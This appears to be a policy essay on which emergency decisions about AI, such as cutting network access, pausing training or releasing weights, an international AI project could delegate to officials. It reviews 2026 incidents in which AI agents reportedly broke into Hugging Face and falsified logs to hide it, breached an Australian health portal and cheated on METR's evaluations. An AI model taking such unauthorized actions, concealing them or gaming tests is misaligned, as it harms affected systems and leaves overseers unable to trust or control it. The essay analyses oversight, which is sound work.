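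Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials on 4 October. At first nothing indicated that it would have a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. By December it had at least helped set the timetable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that members of the administration's task force met the companies on 3 December and agreed on dates. The companies are to set up the internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have the board committee meet by 31 January as well. The dates make it easier to see whether a company has met its commitments, but the White House announced no penalty for missing them.

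### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Of the three arrangements made in 2026, only the US-China channel for AI incidents is between governments. The White House announced it on 25 September after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, along with a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

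Such a channel lets each government inform the other, but it gives neither government, nor any official, the power to stop a system in the other country. A warning could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack without a warning.

The warning can't go out until the company notices what its agent has done and tells its government, and the government decides that the incident is serious enough to report. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consulting firm, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need rules requiring their major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would also have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other, and would probably need technical staff. He thought one likely trigger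 would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other systems in either country. This had already happened outside China. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face and falsified logs to try to hide it, and Australia said that one had breached a government health data portal.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both countries' leaders quickly. That would require someone on duty with the authority to wake them. A week after Bessent's speech, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

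Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the talks included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no AI should be able to launch a major military operation by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The agreement limits what either country may leave to a machine but creates no joint body to check compliance. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the incident channel was operating.

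## Which decisions of an international AI project could be delegated

An international AI project could let an engineer on night duty cut a misbehaving system off from the internet, but its member governments should decide together whether to release a model. Many other decisions, such as pausing a training run, are harder to assign, and the plans for such projects mostly don't specify who would make them. The record of the European Central Bank (ECB), the World Health Organization (WHO) and similar bodies suggests five tests for sorting these decisions, and a simple calculation helps to show when the time saved by delegating is worth the extra mistakes. Faster decisions would have limited benefits, though. In two of the best-documented AI incidents of 2026, most of the time was spent noticing what a system had done and telling those affected.

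### Five tests

A decision is a good candidate for delegation if it meets these conditions:

- The members agree on the goal. The ECB's slow answer to the euro crisis shows how disagreement can hold up even a committee that is able to decide overnight.
- The evidence is observable, so others can check afterwards whether the delegate was right to act. A log of a system connecting to an outside computer meets this condition, but an expert's impression that a model is becoming deceptive does not.
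- Waiting is costly, because the harm grows considerably in the time a council needs to decide.
- Someone can reverse the decision quickly and at a bearable cost.
- The decision has little effect on the balance among members, meaning that it doesn't leave one government with much more money, knowledge or power than the others.

The tests have to be weighed together, not just counted. Speed is a reason to delegate only if waiting does harm, so a decision that can wait a month may as well stay with governments. If a decision is irreversible or shifts the balance among members, urgency alone doesn't justify handing it to an official, and governments should agree in advance on what will happen. Weak evidence is less of an obstacle if the delegated power is mild, like the WHO Director-General's power to declare an emergency.

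### Eight decisions

Suppose the project has a council of member governments, a director who takes no instructions from any of them, and a technical committee of experts. The table applies the tests to eight decisions. The entries are rough judgments, and the details of a real project could change some of them.

| Decision | Agreed goal? | Observable evidence? | Costly to wait? | Reversible? | Little effect on the balance? | Suitable arrangement |
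|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting a system's network access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | The duty officer acts at once and reports to the director |
| Pausing a training run | Mostly | Partly | Sometimes | Yes, at a cost | Partly | The director decides, subject to a 12-hour objection window |
| Responding to stolen weights | For containment | Of the theft, less often of the thief | Yes | Containment only | Containment only | The director contains the theft; governments deal with the thief |
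| Warning states of a danger | Yes | Partly | Yes | Only by a correction | Yes, if all hear at once | The director warns every member, and none can stop the warning |
| Resuming after a pause | Partly | Partly | Seldom | Partly | No | The council votes by a deadline on the director's proposal |
| Starting a much larger run | No | Little | Seldom | Partly | No | The council votes after the technical committee publishes its advice |
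| Releasing a model | No | Partly | Seldom | Not if the weights are public | No | The council votes; the director may withdraw a model that runs on the project's computers |
| Sharing weights or computing power | No | Yes | Seldom | Computing power only | No | Governments agree on a formula, and staff apply it |

An engineer, rather than the director, should probably decide whether to cut a system's network access, because the decision is easy to reverse. The engineer can disconnect the system in minutes and reconnect it the next morning if the alarm was false. The engineer's authority should be narrower for a model that hospitals or tax offices already use, because cutting it off could badly hurt some members. The engineer could instead block connections that the model initiates and leave its users connected.

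A pause is also reversible, since training can restart from a saved copy of the weights, but very expensive computers stand idle in the meantime. The evidence for a pause can be ambiguous, because a model may fail a safety test because it is dangerous or because the test is bad. OpenAI now lets its staff stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it isn't supposed to, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Staff can observe such misuse directly, but a director who wants a pause because a model seems to have become too capable has weaker evidence. If staff have already disconnected the model, there is usually time to give members half a day to object to the pause. The director would need authority to pause at once if the disconnection failed.

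If a model's weights are stolen, staff have to close the route the thief used, cancel passwords and check whether other copies are at risk. They should be able to do this without waiting for ministers, since the delay would have no benefit. Governments should decide whether to accuse another government, impose sanctions or break into the thief's computers to delete the copy, because these responses could start a conflict and governments would have to face any retaliation. Investigators also often can't be sure who was responsible, and the suspect might be a member of the project.

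The director should have a duty to warn members as well as the power, because the member that hosts a faulty system has the most reason to keep quiet about it. Every member should receive the warning at the same time, so that none can exploit the fault before the others know about it. Countries outside the project also need a warning if its system has entered their computers. A false warning does some damage. An early warning could help attackers if it described an unrepaired security flaw, but the first message can leave out such details. The director would report only the facts, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do, and each government would decide how to respond.

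Resuming after a pause needs a different procedure from pausing. Once work has stopped, waiting costs money but seldom endangers anyone, while a premature restart can bring the danger back, and a director whose project is losing time may be too keen to restart. The council should therefore vote on the director's proposal, much as the Executive Board of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) votes on loans that management has prepared. The council should have to vote by a deadline, so that no government can prolong the pause by keeping the matter off the agenda. But if every restart takes weeks, false alarms become expensive and staff will hesitate to report possible dangers. The director should therefore be able to restart without a vote if the technical committee finds that the alarm was false.

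Governments should decide for themselves whether to start a much larger training run. Such a run takes months to plan, so they lose little by discussing it for a few weeks. Members may reasonably disagree about how much danger they would accept in return for new medicines or a military lead. A technical committee can estimate the danger, but it has no special authority on whether the benefits are worth it. A competitor might overtake the project while ministers argue, which is a good reason to set a voting deadline and do without vetoes, but not to let an official accept the danger on behalf of governments that have not agreed to it.

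Whether anyone can reverse a release depends on how the project makes the model available. If people use the model through the project's own computers, the project can withdraw it within minutes, and the director should have the power to order this. If the project releases the weights for anyone to download, no one can recall the copies people have made.

The decision to share weights is almost entirely about the balance among members. A government with its own copy can run the model without the others' consent and might remove its safeguards. Members can return computing power to a common pool, but a country that has had it for six months may have given its own companies a lead. Governments can settle some of these allocations beforehand with a formula, like the capital key for the ECB's bond purchases. The ECB's Executive Board could depart from that formula in 2020, but giving officials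 similar discretion over weights would be much harder to accept, because weights could not be taken back once shared.

### When speed is worth the mistakes

A delegate who decides faster than a council will sometimes act when the council would rightly have held back. Delegation gains when

h(Tc − Td) > p·c·R

Here h is the expected harm from each hour of delay, averaged over real and false alarms, and Tc and Td are the hours the council and the delegate take to decide. The left side is therefore the expected harm that a faster decision prevents. On the right, p is the added chance that the delegate acts wrongly, c is the harm per hour from a wrong act, and R is the number of hours until someone reverses it. Their product is the expected harm from the extra mistakes.

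All the numbers in the following table are invented, though one of them, 48 hours, is also the shortest time the IMF's Executive Board normally has to consider an emergency loan.

| Invented numbers | Cutting network access | Pausing a training run | Publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm per hour of delay (h) | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Council's decision time (Tc) | 48 hours | 48 hours | 336 hours |
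| Delegate's decision time (Td) | 1 hour | 1 hour | 24 hours |
| Added chance of a wrong act (p) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Cost per hour of a wrong act (c) | $100,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Hours until someone reverses it (R) | 48 | 48 | 87,600 |
| Harm prevented, h(Tc − Td) | $2.35 million | $2.35 million | $31.2 million |
| Cost of extra mistakes, p·c·R | $0.96 million | $3.84 million | $87.6 million |

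With these numbers, delegating the power to cut network access is better than leaving it to the council, unless p exceeds about 0.49. The council should do better with decisions to pause a run, because idle computers cost more. But if a mistaken pause could be reversed within 24 hours instead of 48, the extra mistakes would cost $1.92 million and delegation would be better. Being able to reverse mistakes quickly can therefore matter as much as having a delegate who makes few of them.

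With the same numbers, an objection window is worth having before a pause but not before a disconnection, assuming a mistake would be discovered at the same time with or without the window. Each hour of the window allows $50,000 of expected harm, but also avoids an hour of needless disruption if the alarm is false. The expected saving is p·c, which is $80,000 per hour for a pause and $20,000 per hour for a disconnection. If mistakes are discovered within 24 hours of the director's decision, a 12-hour window raises the gain from delegating a pause from $0.43 million to $0.79 million.

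For publishing weights, the harm of delay is the benefits that people miss during the council's two weeks of deliberation. R is ten years in the table, but this limit is arbitrary because nobody can recall the copies. Even a 1 per cent added chance of a mistake then does far more harm than the delay.

The rule treats harm as growing steadily, but a thief may copy weights within minutes, after which further delay matters less. A system that is collecting passwords may do little damage for days and then a great deal on the last day. Nobody has a good estimate of h for a rare disaster, so the rule is more useful for working out what someone would have to believe to favour delegation than for deciding whether to delegate. It also leaves out the possibility that the delegate wrongly fails to act. This is a smaller problem if the council keeps its own power to act, though governments may pay less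 attention if they assume the director is watching.

### One incident under three arrangements

In a hypothetical incident, an unreleased model gets onto the internet during a test at midnight on a Saturday and starts breaking into a university's computers. The table compares how this incident would unfold under three arrangements, using the same invented decision times as before.

| Hour | The council decides | The director decides, with a 12-hour objection window | The director acts and the council reviews |
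|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model gets onto the internet | The same | The same |
| 6 | An alarm reaches the duty officer, who calls the director | The same | The same |
| 7 | The director asks for a council meeting | The director orders a disconnection and notifies the members | The director disconnects the model |
| 19 | Ministers are still consulting their advisers | The window closes without an objection, and staff disconnect the model | Engineers are examining the model offline |
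| 54 | The council votes, and staff disconnect the model | Engineers are examining the model offline | The council confirms the disconnection or ends it |

The model stays online for 54 hours if the council decides, 19 hours if there is an objection window, and 7 hours if the director acts at once. Suppose that at hour 20 the engineers find that a researcher had authorized the connections. The council would then cancel its meeting, and the model would stay online throughout. With the objection window, the model would have been offline for one hour. If the director had acted at once, it would have been offline for 13 hours, at an invented cost of $1.3 million. If only the council could reverse the director's decision, the model would be offline for 47 hours in total, at an invented cost of $4.7 million.

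None of the arrangements shortens the six hours before the alarm. If the alarm had taken ten days to reach the duty officer, the model would have spent 288, 253 or 241 hours online, depending on the arrangement. Letting the director act at once would still save 47 hours compared with waiting for the council, but this would cut the total by 16 per cent rather than 87 per cent.

### The incidents of 2026

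A ten-day delay is realistic. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 108 hours of recorded actions, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, including preparations on other companies' systems. OpenAI's security staff did not receive an alert until 19 July, almost six days after the attack ended, and they began stopping the tests the same day. Even a director who could disconnect the agents instantly would have saved less than a day after that alert.

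In late May, a team at OpenAI had seen an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know that the agents had found a way to communicate with one another. OpenAI's staff blocked a known weakness, rebuilt the affected software and restarted the tests, but by 8 July the agents were back on the internet. The alert of 19 July came 54 days after the first unauthorized internet access, on 26 May.

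This restart is a good argument for making resumption a separate decision with its own procedure. A council could have made the same mistake if nobody had told it about the May sighting. But a rule requiring staff to collect all earlier reports of similar behaviour before a restart might have revealed it.

Hugging Face also did not know who had attacked it when it disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI linked the attack to its own models on 20 July and announced this the next day. Hugging Face stopped the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. A faster response might have helped during those two days, but an official with power over OpenAI's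 systems would first have had to know that the agents were OpenAI's. If a shared body had asked every AI company on 16 July to check its own logs, OpenAI might have found the link up to four days sooner. The body would have needed only the power to issue warnings and ask questions.

OpenAI then delayed its most advanced training runs. It announced on 18 August that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, 40 days after the alert. A council that needed 48 hours, or even two weeks, could have decided on that restart without prolonging the pause, so speed would have been a poor reason to leave the decision to a director.

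In June, another OpenAI agent had got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The dates below are in Australian time and come from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent gets into the portal | |
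| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 29 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team reads the email | 1 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the security flaw | 4 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident | 4 |

Of these 92 days, up to 54 passed before the incident was noticed, and at least 29 more before OpenAI told the agency. The last nine were spent reading the email, checking its claims and passing the news on. By August, no known intrusion was in progress for a director or a council to stop, so a faster way of deciding to disconnect the agent would have saved none of this time.

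The Australian government had not noticed the intrusion either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). That is an understandable reason to wait a day or two, but not 29 days. Kwon told the hearing that it was better to inform people "even with partial information" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026)).

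Reporting an incident is also a decision, and a duty to report within 48 hours of recording one could have saved about 27 of the 29 days. OpenAI seems able to report that fast. Kwon told the same hearing that the company now monitored models in real time during training and had informed the government of New South Wales of a more recent hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The company was under heavy scrutiny by then, so this may not be its normal behavior.

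In October, the parliamentary inquiry recommended that independent experts work inside leading AI companies and report incidents, according to Xinhua. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that the government said on 10 November it would require companies to report immediately when their models misbehave. The review behind this promise only asked officials to consider reporting deadlines and did not set a rule or a starting date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

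Better monitoring and reporting would also make fast decisions more valuable. If a project takes 54 days to notice an intrusion, waiting two more days for a council to decide hardly matters. But if it notices within six hours, those two days make up most of the delay, and an engineer with the authority to disconnect the system could prevent most of the harm.

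## The legitimacy cost of delegating decisions about AI

Delegation always reduces legitimacy somewhat, but AI adds problems that central banks and nuclear inspectors face to a lesser degree. There is no agreed way to measure the danger, and many of the experts have ties to the companies they would judge. Outsiders can see little of the evidence, and the decision may affect which country is the most powerful. A director who halted an expensive training run because experts thought the model too dangerous would be much harder to defend than an engineer who disconnected a system that was breaking into a hospital's computers.

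### No agreed measure of danger

Critics of the European Central Bank disagree about how it should respond to inflation, but seldom about whether inflation is 2 per cent or 40. Measurements of AI can differ by that much. In June 2026 METR, an American research organization that tests AI models, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

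The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The evaluation result depended on how METR scored these attempts.

| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
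| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the standard method put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Counting the cheating as success gave a result about 24 times as high. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

Suppose an international project had to pause training once a model's time horizon passed 50 hours. The run would continue under the standard scoring method but stop under either of the others. Whoever chose the method would in effect decide whether to pause, although the choice would look like a statistical detail. Either choice could be defended, since a model that steals the answer has not done the task, but if the worry is that a model will get around its restrictions, stealing the answer is a better sign of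 danger than failing without cheating.

Experts disagree about figures in other emergencies too. The provisional valuations of Banco Popular in 2017 were billions of euros apart, but the bank's overnight sale showed what a buyer would pay, whereas a sale cannot settle how dangerous an AI model is.

A time horizon also measures a model's ability rather than how dangerous it is. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour, because this suggested OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. But METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide their misbehaviour. This is reasonable, but it means good behaviour can count for or against a model, and a director who stopped a well-behaved model on these grounds would struggle to explain why.

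Governments have begun to agree on testing methods, starting with the easier ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide from nine countries and the EU, but not China. It doesn't cover how to interpret results or how to test how likely a model is to misbehave. For tests of AI agents, it mostly refers readers to other documents.

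### Experts with a stake in the answer

METR could not rely on its own measurement, so it used the long-term trend in AI and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. There is no sign that those scores were wrong. Bank supervisors also depend on banks' own accounts, but they can demand documents and punish false reporting, which an outside evaluator of AI usually can't.

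*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for stricter outside checks on AI companies, describes how much evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Many of the best-qualified people own shares in AI companies, and former employees of a private company may find their shares hard to sell. Banning everyone who owns shares could leave too few auditors, so the proposal would bar only lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and require everyone else to disclose their holdings. People who had recently left a company could do narrow technical work on an audit but not lead it.

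A first set of standards for evaluators, AEF-1, requires them to disclose conflicts of interest and rules out payment that depends on the result. But an evaluator who hopes to be invited back still has a reason to be lenient. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of the auditor's fees. There are few frontier AI companies, and an auditor with only five clients gets an average of 20 per cent of its fees from each.

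Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that foreign policy experts named regulatory capture, in which companies gain power over the governments meant to oversee them, as one of their top concerns.

An international project would still have this problem if it built its own models. Its engineers might have to judge a training run they had worked on for a year. If the project hired a company, as Forethought proposes, the company would hold most of the evidence.

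### What outsiders cannot check

OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's June post before publication. METR says the staff were checking for confidential information and that the review did not change its conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR had accepted a similar review when it evaluated an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

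In return for confidentiality, METR saw the model's unedited reasoning and learned about incidents inside OpenAI. Evaluators who insisted on publishing everything would probably see less.

A project's director would often have good reasons for secrecy. If test questions become public, developers may train later models on them, which makes the scores meaningless. The answers to a test about biological weapons may themselves be dangerous. The ECB could publish an account of its meeting of 18 March 2020 within about three weeks, but the director might never be able to publish the main evidence for a halt. Representatives of the member governments could read that evidence in a secure room, as German members of parliament did with the ECB's papers, but this would not help countries outside the project, which would also bear the risk.

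Outsiders may not know which system to ask about, because AI companies keep many versions of their models, including some that only their staff use. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that an auditor can be right about the version they examined and still miss a riskier one.

### Stopping, proceeding and the balance of power

A government with much more capable AI than its rivals might gain a large military or economic advantage, though how large is unclear. Perry World House's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (2025) records that participants in a panel on US-China competition criticized the "AGI race" as ill-defined, with no clear account of what winning would mean. Experts in Brandt and Segal's survey were divided on how many actors would be able to develop frontier AI in 2035, with 46 per cent expecting only a few and 54 per cent expecting dozens.

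Governments nevertheless behave as if the advantage were real. After Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed in September 2026 that companies slow down, Trump rejected new limits because he thought they would help China. Chinese officials called the proposal an American attempt to contain their country, according to Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*. An international official who ordered a pause could face the same suspicion of helping the other side, however good the evidence.

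Repeated pauses weaken the usual argument for giving an official more power to stop than to proceed. The argument is that a mistaken pause wastes some computer time, while a mistaken decision to proceed may do irreversible harm. This is convincing for a single pause, but delays add up. Suppose a project is six months ahead of a rival that never pauses, and its director orders four two-week pauses a year. The project loses 56 days a year, and its lead is gone in a little over three years. It may not be able to regain that lead, even though each pause was reversible. A government that wanted to slow the project could also encourage its experts to raise frequent alarms.

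Pausing would be less of a sacrifice if rivals had to pause too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement aims to achieve this. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues want the United States and China to lead it, with verification because the two don't trust each other. But the two governments would have to agree to it, and in September they suspected each other's motives.

### Whom the public would trust

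Surveys show some support for international bodies, but none of those below seems to have included a question about whether an official should be able to stop an AI system overnight.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. Putting safety before innovation raised support for a proposal by 12 percentage points, while making the rules international rather than national raised it by only about 3 points. Support for international rules was weakest in the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for an international project. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

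Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 American adults in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to manage and operate very capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". They interpret this as having no opinion, but some of these respondents may have distrusted every option. Of those who chose another answer, more than half picked a multinational or a public-private partnership. Respondents who worried more about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms, so support for an international body might fall if relations with China got worse.

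Americans seem to want someone to be able to slow AI down. In a Quinnipiac University poll of September 2026, 30 per cent wanted to pause the development of powerful AI until someone could assess its safety, and another 47 per cent wanted to slow it, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. But 69 per cent thought it important to keep competing with China, and they might become less patient with pauses that let China catch up.

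Legitimacy would also depend on who seemed to be in charge. In Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, a median of 53 per cent of respondents across 25 countries trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. The lower trust in the United States is awkward for Forethought's plan, which would give it 52 per cent of the equity.

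### Remedies and what they leave unsolved

A stopping power that expires would limit the harm from repeated pauses. The director might be allowed to stop a run for 72 hours at a time, and for 14 days a year in total, without the council's consent. The yearly limit matters more, because without it the director could order a new pause whenever the last one ended. The rules would also have to specify what happens if the time runs out before the council votes. If training restarts automatically, governments that want it to continue need only delay the vote, and if it stays paused, their opponents can do the same. Restarting seems the better default when the only evidence is a disputed test, but training should stay paused if the model has broken out of its restrictions.

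Published reasons would help with disputed measurements, especially if the project announced its scoring method before the test, as *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends. The director then couldn't choose whichever method gave the preferred answer. But METR had a standard method and still didn't trust the result, so the project should also publish the results of the other methods.

Recorded dissent would let governments see whether the experts disagreed about the facts or about how much risk to accept. *Frontier AI Auditing* would also put the company's objections and the auditors' replies in the record. But an expert who signs a dissent may annoy their government or a future employer, so the project might have to keep the names secret for a few years.

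Limits on how many committee members come from one country or have ties to one company would address both conflicts of interest and national rivalry. But these limits would not enlarge the small pool of experts, and members whom governments chose for balance might vote as their governments wished.

A director who has ordered a halt may be slow to admit a mistake, so a separate panel could have the power to order work to resume after a false alarm.

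Compensation from a common fund would spread the cost of a mistaken halt among the members, although it could not restore a lost lead over a rival. If idle computers cost a hypothetical $400,000 an hour, a needless two-day halt would cost $19.2 million. The fund should pay whenever a halt turns out to have been unnecessary, even if the director acted reasonably. Without an agreed measure of danger, it would be hard to prove that a halt was wrongful, and a director who feared such a finding might hesitate to order a halt.

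### Whether governments should keep the decision

The case that these remedies suffice is strongest for short stops, because a yearly limit would restrict the damage a biased or mistaken director could do. If governments keep the decision, they may not make it in time. Until they meet, the company or the country that hosts the computers decides by leaving the system on. People also don't always trust governments more. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), only 31 per cent of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, against an average of 54 per cent across the countries surveyed.

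Those who want governments to decide can reply that people accept a central bank's decisions because they can see whether prices are stable. If a director prevents a disaster by ordering a pause, people see only idle computers. Recording an expert's dissent also doesn't give voters a say in how much danger to accept. A government that thinks a pause has given its rival an advantage may ignore the order, or leave the project and take its computers with it. Waiting two days for a council to decide may be better than running that risk.

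This reply is convincing for long pauses and for any decision to proceed. It is much weaker when logs show that a model is already inside someone else's computers, because most of the harm may occur within two days. The hardest case is a halt based only on a disputed test. A director could reasonably be allowed to stop the run for a day or two and present the evidence, but governments should then decide whether the pause continues.
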